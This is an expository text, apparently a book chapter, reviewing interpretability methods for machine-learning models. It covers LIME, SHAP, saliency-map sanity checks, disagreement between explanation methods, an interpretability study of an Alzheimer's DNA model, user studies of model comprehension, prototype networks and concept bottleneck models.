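### LIME: a simple model around one case

A well-known example of model induction is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single prediction by any classifier. It works in five steps:

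1. Split the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts, and report how much each part counts.

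Suppose a spam filter gives a message a 0.6 probability of being spam, and only the words "prize" and "click" matter. With "prize" alone the probability is 0.3, with "click" alone it is 0.2, and with neither it is 0.1. No linear formula fits all four results, because the words add more together than they do separately. If LIME tries each version once and gives the original a weight of 1, the one-word versions ½ each and the empty version ⅕, the best fit is

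probability ≈ 0.34 × (prize) + 0.24 × (click)

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. This gives 0.58 for the original message, which is nearly right, but 0 for the empty one, where the filter gives 0.1. If all four versions had the same weight, "prize" would count for 0.30 and "click" for 0.20, with a constant of 0.05. The explanation therefore depends partly on how quickly the weights shrink with distance, which is a setting of LIME and has nothing to do with the filter.

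LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance. An email with 45 relevant words has about 35 trillion possible versions, so LIME can try only a small random sample, and a second run may give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to models simple enough to check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. On average, LIME identified over 90% of the words that the model had used. This is good evidence for simple models, but weaker evidence for the complex models that people most want to explain, because nobody has a list of correct answers for those.

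### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It starts from the model's output when no features are known, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order. For the spam message, there are only two:

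| Order | "Prize" adds | "Click" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Prize" first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| "Click" first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These averages are called Shapley values. Added to the starting value of 0.1, they give exactly 0.6, the filter's output.

With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

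The sum covers every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f is the model's output when only the listed features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only this one has three properties:

- the numbers add up to the model's output;
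- a feature that is absent gets zero;
- if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

This makes SHAP less arbitrary than LIME, but the proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown. A program cannot delete a borrower's age as it can delete a word from an email, so SHAP averages the model's output over the values the feature might have. Ideally, these values should be plausible given what is known about the person, but many programs simplify the calculation by treating features as independent. When explaining a 19-year-old's score, such a program may include the model's output for a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. The model's output for this impossible borrower may not be sensible, because the training data contains no such people.

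Exact calculation is also slow. The 23 features in the home-equity data can be present or absent in about 8.4 million combinations for each applicant. A version called Kernel SHAP therefore tests only a sample of combinations. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the results, but it chooses the weights so that the fit approximates the Shapley values.

For a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's figure and the average. If the average is taken over applicants who only just passed, SHAP gives the same differences for the invented credit scorecard as the method in the American commentary. A different comparison group would produce different reasons.

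### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a readable explanation matched the black box's predictions in every case, nobody would need the black box. So if a black box is worth keeping, any readable explanation must differ from it somewhere. A user who doesn't know where they differ cannot fully trust the explanation or the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues concede part of this, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model.

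This argument is strong against a surrogate that is supposed to predict the black box's output for every input, but much weaker against explanations that give less information. The Shapley values for the spam message do not determine how the filter works. A different filter that gave 0.4 for "prize" alone and 0.3 for "click" alone, with the other two outputs unchanged, would have the same Shapley values. The explanation is accurate for both filters but could not replace either, because it leaves out their outputs for messages with only one of the words.

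Crook and colleagues similarly distinguish fidelity from completeness, which means citing everything that affected the output. They argue that a faithful but incomplete explanation is often enough and can be better than a complete one, since a long list of causes may hide the one that reveals a fault. They also cite psychological research in which people preferred explanations that gave a few relevant causes.

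An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues supports the use of explanations added after training. They trained a support vector machine to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on withheld messages, but they used LIME to show that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing "Posting" were about atheism. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second version, which was less accurate on the withheld messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). The few words LIME identified were enough to reveal the fault, although they were far from a full description of the classifier.

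A partial explanation is much less useful for showing that a model has no faults. Crook and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps of images show only the most important features and so may miss a smaller effect from a feature such as a person's sex or race.

Crook and colleagues accept that methods that examine only inputs and outputs can pick out the wrong features, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have done. They expect more from methods that use a network's internal workings, provided researchers test which of these methods are faithful.

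### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Rudin objects that these maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the map explaining why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. Crook and colleagues reply that a map can still reveal that a network is relying on something irrelevant, such as the background.

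A saliency map can help explain a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially. Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, produced nearly the same map even when the whole network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

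Two other methods had mixed results. Both multiply the gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel values, so the image itself remains visible in the map. After the researchers scrambled several layers, the outline of a bird was still recognisable, so someone judging by eye could easily have thought that the explanation still worked. But the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer matched the original.

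In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the first test depend on the images and the task. The researchers made images that each contained a digit and another shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, as did plain gradients. Its failure in the original test is therefore a reason for caution, but does not prove that its maps are always useless.

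*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable. The classifier's maps changed considerably when the researchers scrambled its weights, although one of the two measures showed more similarity than the other. This is encouraging, but passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on a network's weights without showing what the network does with the highlighted area.

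### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 said they had often found that two methods explained the same prediction differently. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against.

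The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, they counted how many of the top five features each pair of methods shared. This measure makes agreement look better than it is, because two lists of five features picked at random from the seven would share 71% of their entries on average. The methods' rankings of the features are more informative. For ten of the 15 pairs, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants.

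Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels was only 0.001.

Disagreement does not always mean that one of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. The credit scorecard is simple enough to check by hand. For the applicant with four years of credit history, one missed payment and $15,000 of debt, three of the methods give these results:

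| Method | Credit history | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (effect of one more unit) | +5 | −20 | −2 |
| Gradient × input (points from this feature) | +20 | −20 | −30 |
| SHAP (compared with those who just passed) | −20 | −10 | +20 |

The biggest factor against the applicant is missed payments in the first row, debt in the second and credit history in the third. Each row is correct about the formula, but a lender that reported only "the most important factor" would give different reasons depending on which software it used. With a black box, it is also hard to tell whether two methods disagree because they measure different things or because one has failed. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, perhaps because complex models are harder to approximate.

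In one study, researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same mistake. Unlike adding an explanation afterwards, this training changes the model, so it could reduce accuracy.

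### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

Explaining a black box can also suggest something new about the world. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) report in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* that the network can detect Alzheimer's disease with high accuracy from short fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood.

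In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, investigated how Pleiades diagnoses Alzheimer's and reported the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The researchers first trained small models, called probes, to read particular facts from the network's internal values. The probes could recover both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment, but this did not prove that Pleiades used either for its diagnosis. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into simpler components, and traced which components affected the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

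They next tested whether a simple model could use the same clue. Seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of DNA gave 2,478 possible features. The researchers repeated feature selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 features selected at least 90 times. A logistic regression with these 11 features had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Similar models that used only methylation or only the estimated mix of cell types scored 0.55 and 0.54, close to guessing. Combining all three kinds of feature raised the AUC to 0.84.

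It is unclear whether the simple 11-feature model kept the accuracy of Pleiades. Goodfire describes Pleiades as comparable to leading blood-protein tests, but the text of its report gives no AUC for the full network on the same 25 people. Even with that figure, the comparison would be very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the simple model's AUC runs from 0.56, slightly better than guessing, to 0.95, nearly perfect. A high AUC would also not confirm that the explanation is faithful to Pleiades.

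The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about black boxes. Rudin argues that an interpretable model can use any pattern a black box finds, and here a logistic regression apparently could. Crook and colleagues doubt that this holds in every field, and point to images and language, where decades of work with hand-made features fell well short of deep learning. The researchers decided to focus on fragment length only after studying the black box. Rudin accepts black boxes for exploring data, as long as they do not make the final high-stakes decisions.

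The discovery is still a hypothesis. Researchers already use fragment patterns to look for early signs of cancer, but Goodfire knew of no systematic attempt to apply them to Alzheimer's. The 11 features could reflect the disease or some other difference between the patients and the healthy volunteers. The combined model scored only 0.51 on a dataset of people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time.

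## What people understand when shown a model

An explanation can be faithful to its model and still fail because the person reading it misunderstands it. Researchers have studied this in experiments, but they have measured different things:

- whether people can predict what the model will do;
- whether they feel that they understand it;
- whether they trust it appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong;
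- whether they make better decisions with it.

Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the others. A teacher might correctly predict that a model will flag a pupil but not realize that the model is wrong about that pupil.

### Predicting a model's output

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The housing models predicted which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

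Everyone saw a summary of the model that included how important each feature was overall. They also saw one of these:

- a decision tree, with its diagram;
- a linear regression, with its formula;
- a random forest, with no further information;
- a random forest, with a SHAP chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. For each model, they predicted how it would classify one student or house. They then saw another student or house with the model's output, and named the feature that most influenced the model's classifications overall.

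Participants did slightly better with the black boxes on both tests, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Each person answered each question only once per model, so the surveys could have missed a moderate difference. Results for the two versions of the forest also varied between groups. School staff predicted the plain forest best, while property workers did best on the forest with the SHAP chart and much worse on the plain forest than on the tree.

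People can also pass the prediction test without understanding the model. A teacher who sees poor first-year grades will expect the student to fail, and a fairly accurate model will usually predict the same. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) balances cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, so that guessing the true answer doesn't help. Bell and colleagues used randomly chosen cases, so some of their participants' success probably came from knowing about schools or houses.

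### Why tree diagrams misled people

People were worst at naming the most important feature when they had the decision tree. In the housing survey, 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 chose the size above ground and 20 chose the house's grade, so at most 30 were right. With the SHAP chart, 75 of 88 chose the grade. In the school survey, 16 of the 83 people who saw the tree named the mother's education or the quality of family relationships, compared with only one of the 237 answers about the other models.

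Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the question at the top of the tree or one at the end of a branch. But a feature's importance usually depends on every question that uses it. Suppose the first question, about living area, prevents 60 errors, and two later questions about the house's grade prevent 40 each. Grade is then more important because its two questions prevent 80 errors in total, even though neither is at the top.

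The wording of the test made this worse. Participants saw a single house but had to name the most important feature for the whole model, and some answered for that house instead. This mistake rarely led to a wrong answer with the SHAP chart, because the top feature for one house was almost always the top feature overall.

Linear regression had the opposite problem. People were good at naming its most important feature but relatively poor at predicting its output, which requires combining all the terms in the formula. A readable model can therefore make some questions easy and others hard. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) also found that people understood charts of feature importance more accurately than either a display of the model's full structure or counterfactuals. The result for counterfactuals matters for lenders that hope to meet their legal duties with counterfactual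 reasons.

### Where the black boxes were more accurate

Bell and colleagues measured precision as well as accuracy because the school could tutor only a quarter of its students and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Precision here is the share of the highest-ranked quarter of students who failed, or of houses that sold for at least $645,000.

| Model | School: accuracy | School: precision | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision |
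|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best black box was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best interpretable model on each task. The only large gap was in precision on housing, where XGBoost led by 7 points. If each model selected a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, that would mean about 380 more correct choices. Accuracy can be similar despite such a gap because it counts every house equally, including the many obviously cheap ones, while precision depends on which houses the model ranks highest.

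The gap between XGBoost and the best interpretable model may be smaller than it looks. About a quarter of the houses sold for $645,000 or more, so precision (the share of selected houses that are expensive) should be close to recall (the share of expensive houses that the model selects). The random forest has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.77, but XGBoost has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.77. XGBoost leads the best interpretable model by only 3 points in recall.

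Survey participants saw a random forest, not XGBoost, and it was only as precise as the decision tree on the housing task and the linear regression on the school task. The surveys are good evidence that people can find a black box no harder to use than a readable model, but weaker evidence that the same black box is more accurate.

### Feeling that one understands

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, measured perceived explainability instead. They trained five kinds of model to detect heart disease from 13 facts about a patient and brain tumours from scans. Medical students, 100 for the first task and 101 for the second, saw a picture of how each model reached a prediction and rated the explanation from 1 to 7 without knowing how accurate the models were.

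| Model | Accuracy, heart disease | Accuracy, brain scans | Perceived explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.4% | 89.5% | Lowest |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 65.7% | Middle |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 66.0% | Highest |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 58.0% | Highest |
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 44.5% | Middle |

On charts like DARPA's, explainability rises and accuracy falls at each step from neural networks through forests, support vector machines and trees to linear regression. The students' ratings of explainability formed only three levels. Linear regression was the least accurate model but seemed no easier for them to understand than a support vector machine. The forest seemed as clear to them as a single tree and was more accurate on both tasks, so choosing the forest over the tree involved no trade-off.

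The accuracy lost by avoiding the neural network depended on the task. On heart disease, only linear regression was significantly less accurate than the other models. On brain scans, the network led by 23 percentage points. An earlier study by the same group (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021) used four datasets and also concluded that the trade-off is "much less gradual" than people assume and varies with the situation.

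This comparison has two weaknesses. The linear regression scored 44.5%, below the 55% it would have scored by always answering "no tumour", so it poorly represents simple models. The forest contained 100 trees, but Herm and colleagues suggest that students rated it like a single tree because its picture was also tree-shaped.

In a second experiment with 98 participants, each of five kinds of explanation for the network's output on a scan received higher ratings than no explanation. The researchers deliberately studied which explanations people prefer, correct or not.

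How well people feel they understand a model can easily differ from how well they do when tested on it. The medical students gave decision trees some of the highest ratings, while the participants in Bell's surveys were worst at naming a tree's most important feature. The people and tasks were different, but the contrast is a good reason not to substitute ratings for a test.

### Following a model and catching its mistakes

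Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested prediction, trust and decisions together in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, people recruited online (1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 respectively) estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw a black box. The model used either two features or eight, but its rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

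The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

People who saw this short formula were much better at predicting the model's output. Based on the published statistics, one of them chosen at random in the first experiment would beat a random person from the other groups roughly 73% of the time. But people who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than every other group, including those who saw no formula.

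Being better able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, those with the clear model reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but this did not affect their estimates. In every group, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

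The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million because its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people with a black box. The effect was fairly small. In the three experiments that found it, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the black box would have corrected the price more about 55% to 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

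The effect also depended on the procedure. It disappeared in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it essentially disappeared for people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers in the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, a hospital or bank could keep a readable model but ask staff for their own judgement first, and have the software flag unusual cases.

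### When cost experts prefer a readable model

Professionals may want explanations for reasons that these tests leave out. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German car manufacturer which model they would use to estimate the cost of a design change. Each expert considered 16 situations, making 640 choices in total.

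| Model | Average error (lower is better) | Perceived explainability (1–7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past products | 13.8 | 6.7 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 11.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Boosted trees | 8.8 | 2.7 | 26% |

The experts knew these error figures, but in about three-quarters of cases they did not choose the most accurate model, whose error was a fifth lower than linear regression's. They valued explainability more when estimated costs were 20% over target rather than 5%, and when production was 66 months away rather than 45. Each difference shifted their ratings by about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale between accuracy and explainability. Project unpredictability shifted them by 0.4 points.

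The experts' comments help to explain this. When a car is 20% over its target cost, colleagues question every part, and the cost expert has to say what is driving the cost. The exact size of the gap matters less because it is clearly too big. When the car is 5% over, the expert needs to be sure that the gap is only 5%. One expert saw little point in precise calculations when everything would look different in two months.

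These choices show what the experts value, but not whether a readable model would improve their cost estimates. Most of the experts had little experience of machine learning, and the manufacturer funded the study. Even so, the choices usefully complement the surveys of lay people, because someone who must defend an estimate in a meeting needs a model that explains the number as well as getting it right.

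### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The group found the same pattern in its 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI.

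People's performance improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This finding is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance. It also does not show that explanations help a human-AI team outperform the AI alone. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, describes teams that outperform both the person and the AI as "elusive", and warns that judging teams by accuracy alone may encourage unfair decisions.

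The results are mixed partly because an explanation can improve a decision only if it tells people something they would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments from this point of view. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already tell from reading it.

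The subject of an explanation also matters. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree on another model's mistakes to tell users where that model was likely to go wrong. In an income-prediction task, this kind of information helped people judge when to trust the model. Explanations written to persuade seem to hinder users. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with persuasive ones.

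### Lay users and expert auditors

Supporters of interpretable models can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people for too short a time. Participants in Bell's surveys spent about nine or ten minutes on the questions, and nothing depended on their answers. An expert who audits a model over several months can learn how it works, compare it with the data and correct it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through crowdwork sites gain less from AI than other participants do, and they caution that their results do not establish long-term effects.

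The apartment study supports this reply. The researchers could build a misleading case because they read the formula and saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Participants who saw the same formula were busy estimating prices and mostly missed the weakness. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule were also reviewing a model, before anyone used it on patients.

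However, the evidence about auditors comes mainly from individual projects, often described by the people who ran them. Expertise also does not guarantee good judgement. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, data scientists often resolved conflicting explanations by picking their favourite method. A fairer test would take a model with several hidden faults, give some teams of experts a readable version and others a black box with explanations, and count how many faults each team found in a month.

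Researchers would still learn little from such a test about the people a model judges. A refused borrower or a defendant may have only a few minutes to read an explanation and no training in statistics, much like the participants in the short experiments. The results suggest giving these borrowers and defendants a brief account of the few facts that mattered to the decision, one that researchers have tested on similar readers, rather than the whole model.

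## Image recognition with prototypes and named concepts

Rule lists and additive models need features that already mean something, such as a borrower's missed payment, but a single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, nearly all of these numbers change, even though the picture still shows the same woodpecker. A rule such as "if pixel 30,112 is bright, predict woodpecker" would therefore be easy to read but useless for recognising woodpeckers.

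The features a neural network learns rarely have names, which leads to opacity of scale, as in Burrell's digit reader. Researchers have tried to keep the network but make its last steps readable, either by comparing parts of a picture with parts of known pictures or by translating the picture into named concepts. Unlike a saliency map, both kinds of explanation are part of the model's calculation. Many tests of these methods use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

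### Comparing a bird with known birds

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, built a prototype network called ProtoPNet. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is a list of at least 128 numbers describing one area of the picture.
2. The model compares the cells with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a cell copied from a training photograph, so the program can display the patch it came from.
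3. For each prototype, the model finds the most similar of the 49 cells and records the similarity.
4. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the highest score wins.

The formula for similarity is

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where d is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a distance of 1 scores only 0.7.

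In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. If both similarities have a weight of 1, they add 10.9 points to the score for that species. A user can look at each part beside its prototype and judge whether they match.

To make such matches likely, training uses a loss that falls when a photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and rises when it has one close to another species' prototype. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. Finally, it adjusts the weights, pushing those that connect a species to other species' prototypes towards zero. Without this step, the program might classify a bird as a sparrow mainly because it does not look like a gull.

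Chen and colleagues trained six networks with and without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes made two of the networks more accurate and four less accurate, by up to 3.5 percentage points. The best network without prototypes beat the best one with them by 2.1 points. Adding the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, but users then have to check 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. Combining three networks without prototypes would probably have raised their accuracy too.

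### Do the matches look alike to people?

"This head looks like that head" explains a prediction only if people see the resemblance. The network that produces the cells is still a black box, and it may place two cells close together because of colour, shape or something a person would never notice.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in two ways in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They first changed the pixels of correctly classified photographs by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to see. In one example, the model had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. After the change, it matched the same prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach, and still named the right species.

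Someone has to calculate such changes deliberately, so the other experiment is more worrying in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 species as heavily compressed JPEGs and left those of the other 100 species unchanged, as might happen when a dataset comes from several sources. When they gave the trained model an uncompressed version of a photograph from the compressed group, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look nearly the same. The model had learned to use traces of the compression, and the displayed patches did not show this. Training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

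*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 950 people recruited online. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's matches for a single prediction believed 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, people's similarity ratings barely correlated with the model's (0.06).

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. On photographs the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with a heat map of an ordinary network, so the model designed to be interpretable was less helpful here than an explanation added afterwards. On photographs the ordinary network had got wrong, participants with heat maps did hardly better than guessing (26.4%).

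*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes this study for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the similarity scores that the models use. But showing everything might not have helped. Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree, which has 511 decision points, because the full version overwhelmed people in pilot studies.

Participants also said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. These margins are much larger than the accuracy lost by using prototypes on the bird photographs. But people who believe more than half of a model's wrong predictions may be overvaluing its explanations.

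### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 112 yes-or-no features to classify the birds, and ten signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, to grade 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3.

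They trained the two parts of the model in three ways. In independent training, the label part learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concepts that the first part predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts together to reduce

label loss + λ × concept loss

where a small λ lets the model distort the concepts if that improves the label.

| Model | Birds misclassified | Typical error in knee grade |
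|---|---|---|
| Concept model, independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Concept model, sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Concept model, joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because that network had the same concept labels, though its predictions did not have to pass through them. Compared with that network, the best concept model made 3.7 more mistakes per 100 birds but did at least as well on knees. This difference makes sense because radiologists use the knee concepts to grade arthritis, so the concepts contain most of what the model needs. On knees, the sequential model also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data.

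Concepts can also protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes, so that each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the model sees it against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with the scenery.

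The main expense is labelling. For CUB, online workers rather than bird experts labelled 312 features of each photograph, giving almost 3.7 million answers in total. Only one worker labelled each photograph, and some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photograph of a species the majority answer for that species, and kept only the 112 features that were common enough. Radiologists labelled the knee X-rays. Their time costs more, but a doctor who is already reading an X-ray can record a few extra signs fairly cheaply.

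In return, a user can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that one value and the model updates the grade. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also substantially improved bird identification, but only after several groups of features were corrected. These gains probably overstate what people would achieve, because a program supplied the recorded answers in place of a radiologist or birdwatcher.

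The joint bird model was the most accurate without corrections, but independently trained models improved the most when corrected. In one joint knee model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate, evidently because the model's "bone spur" score had come to measure something other than bone spurs.

### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about something other than the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicted a person's sex more accurately by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". This made the explanation false, since the person's age was not the reason for the prediction.

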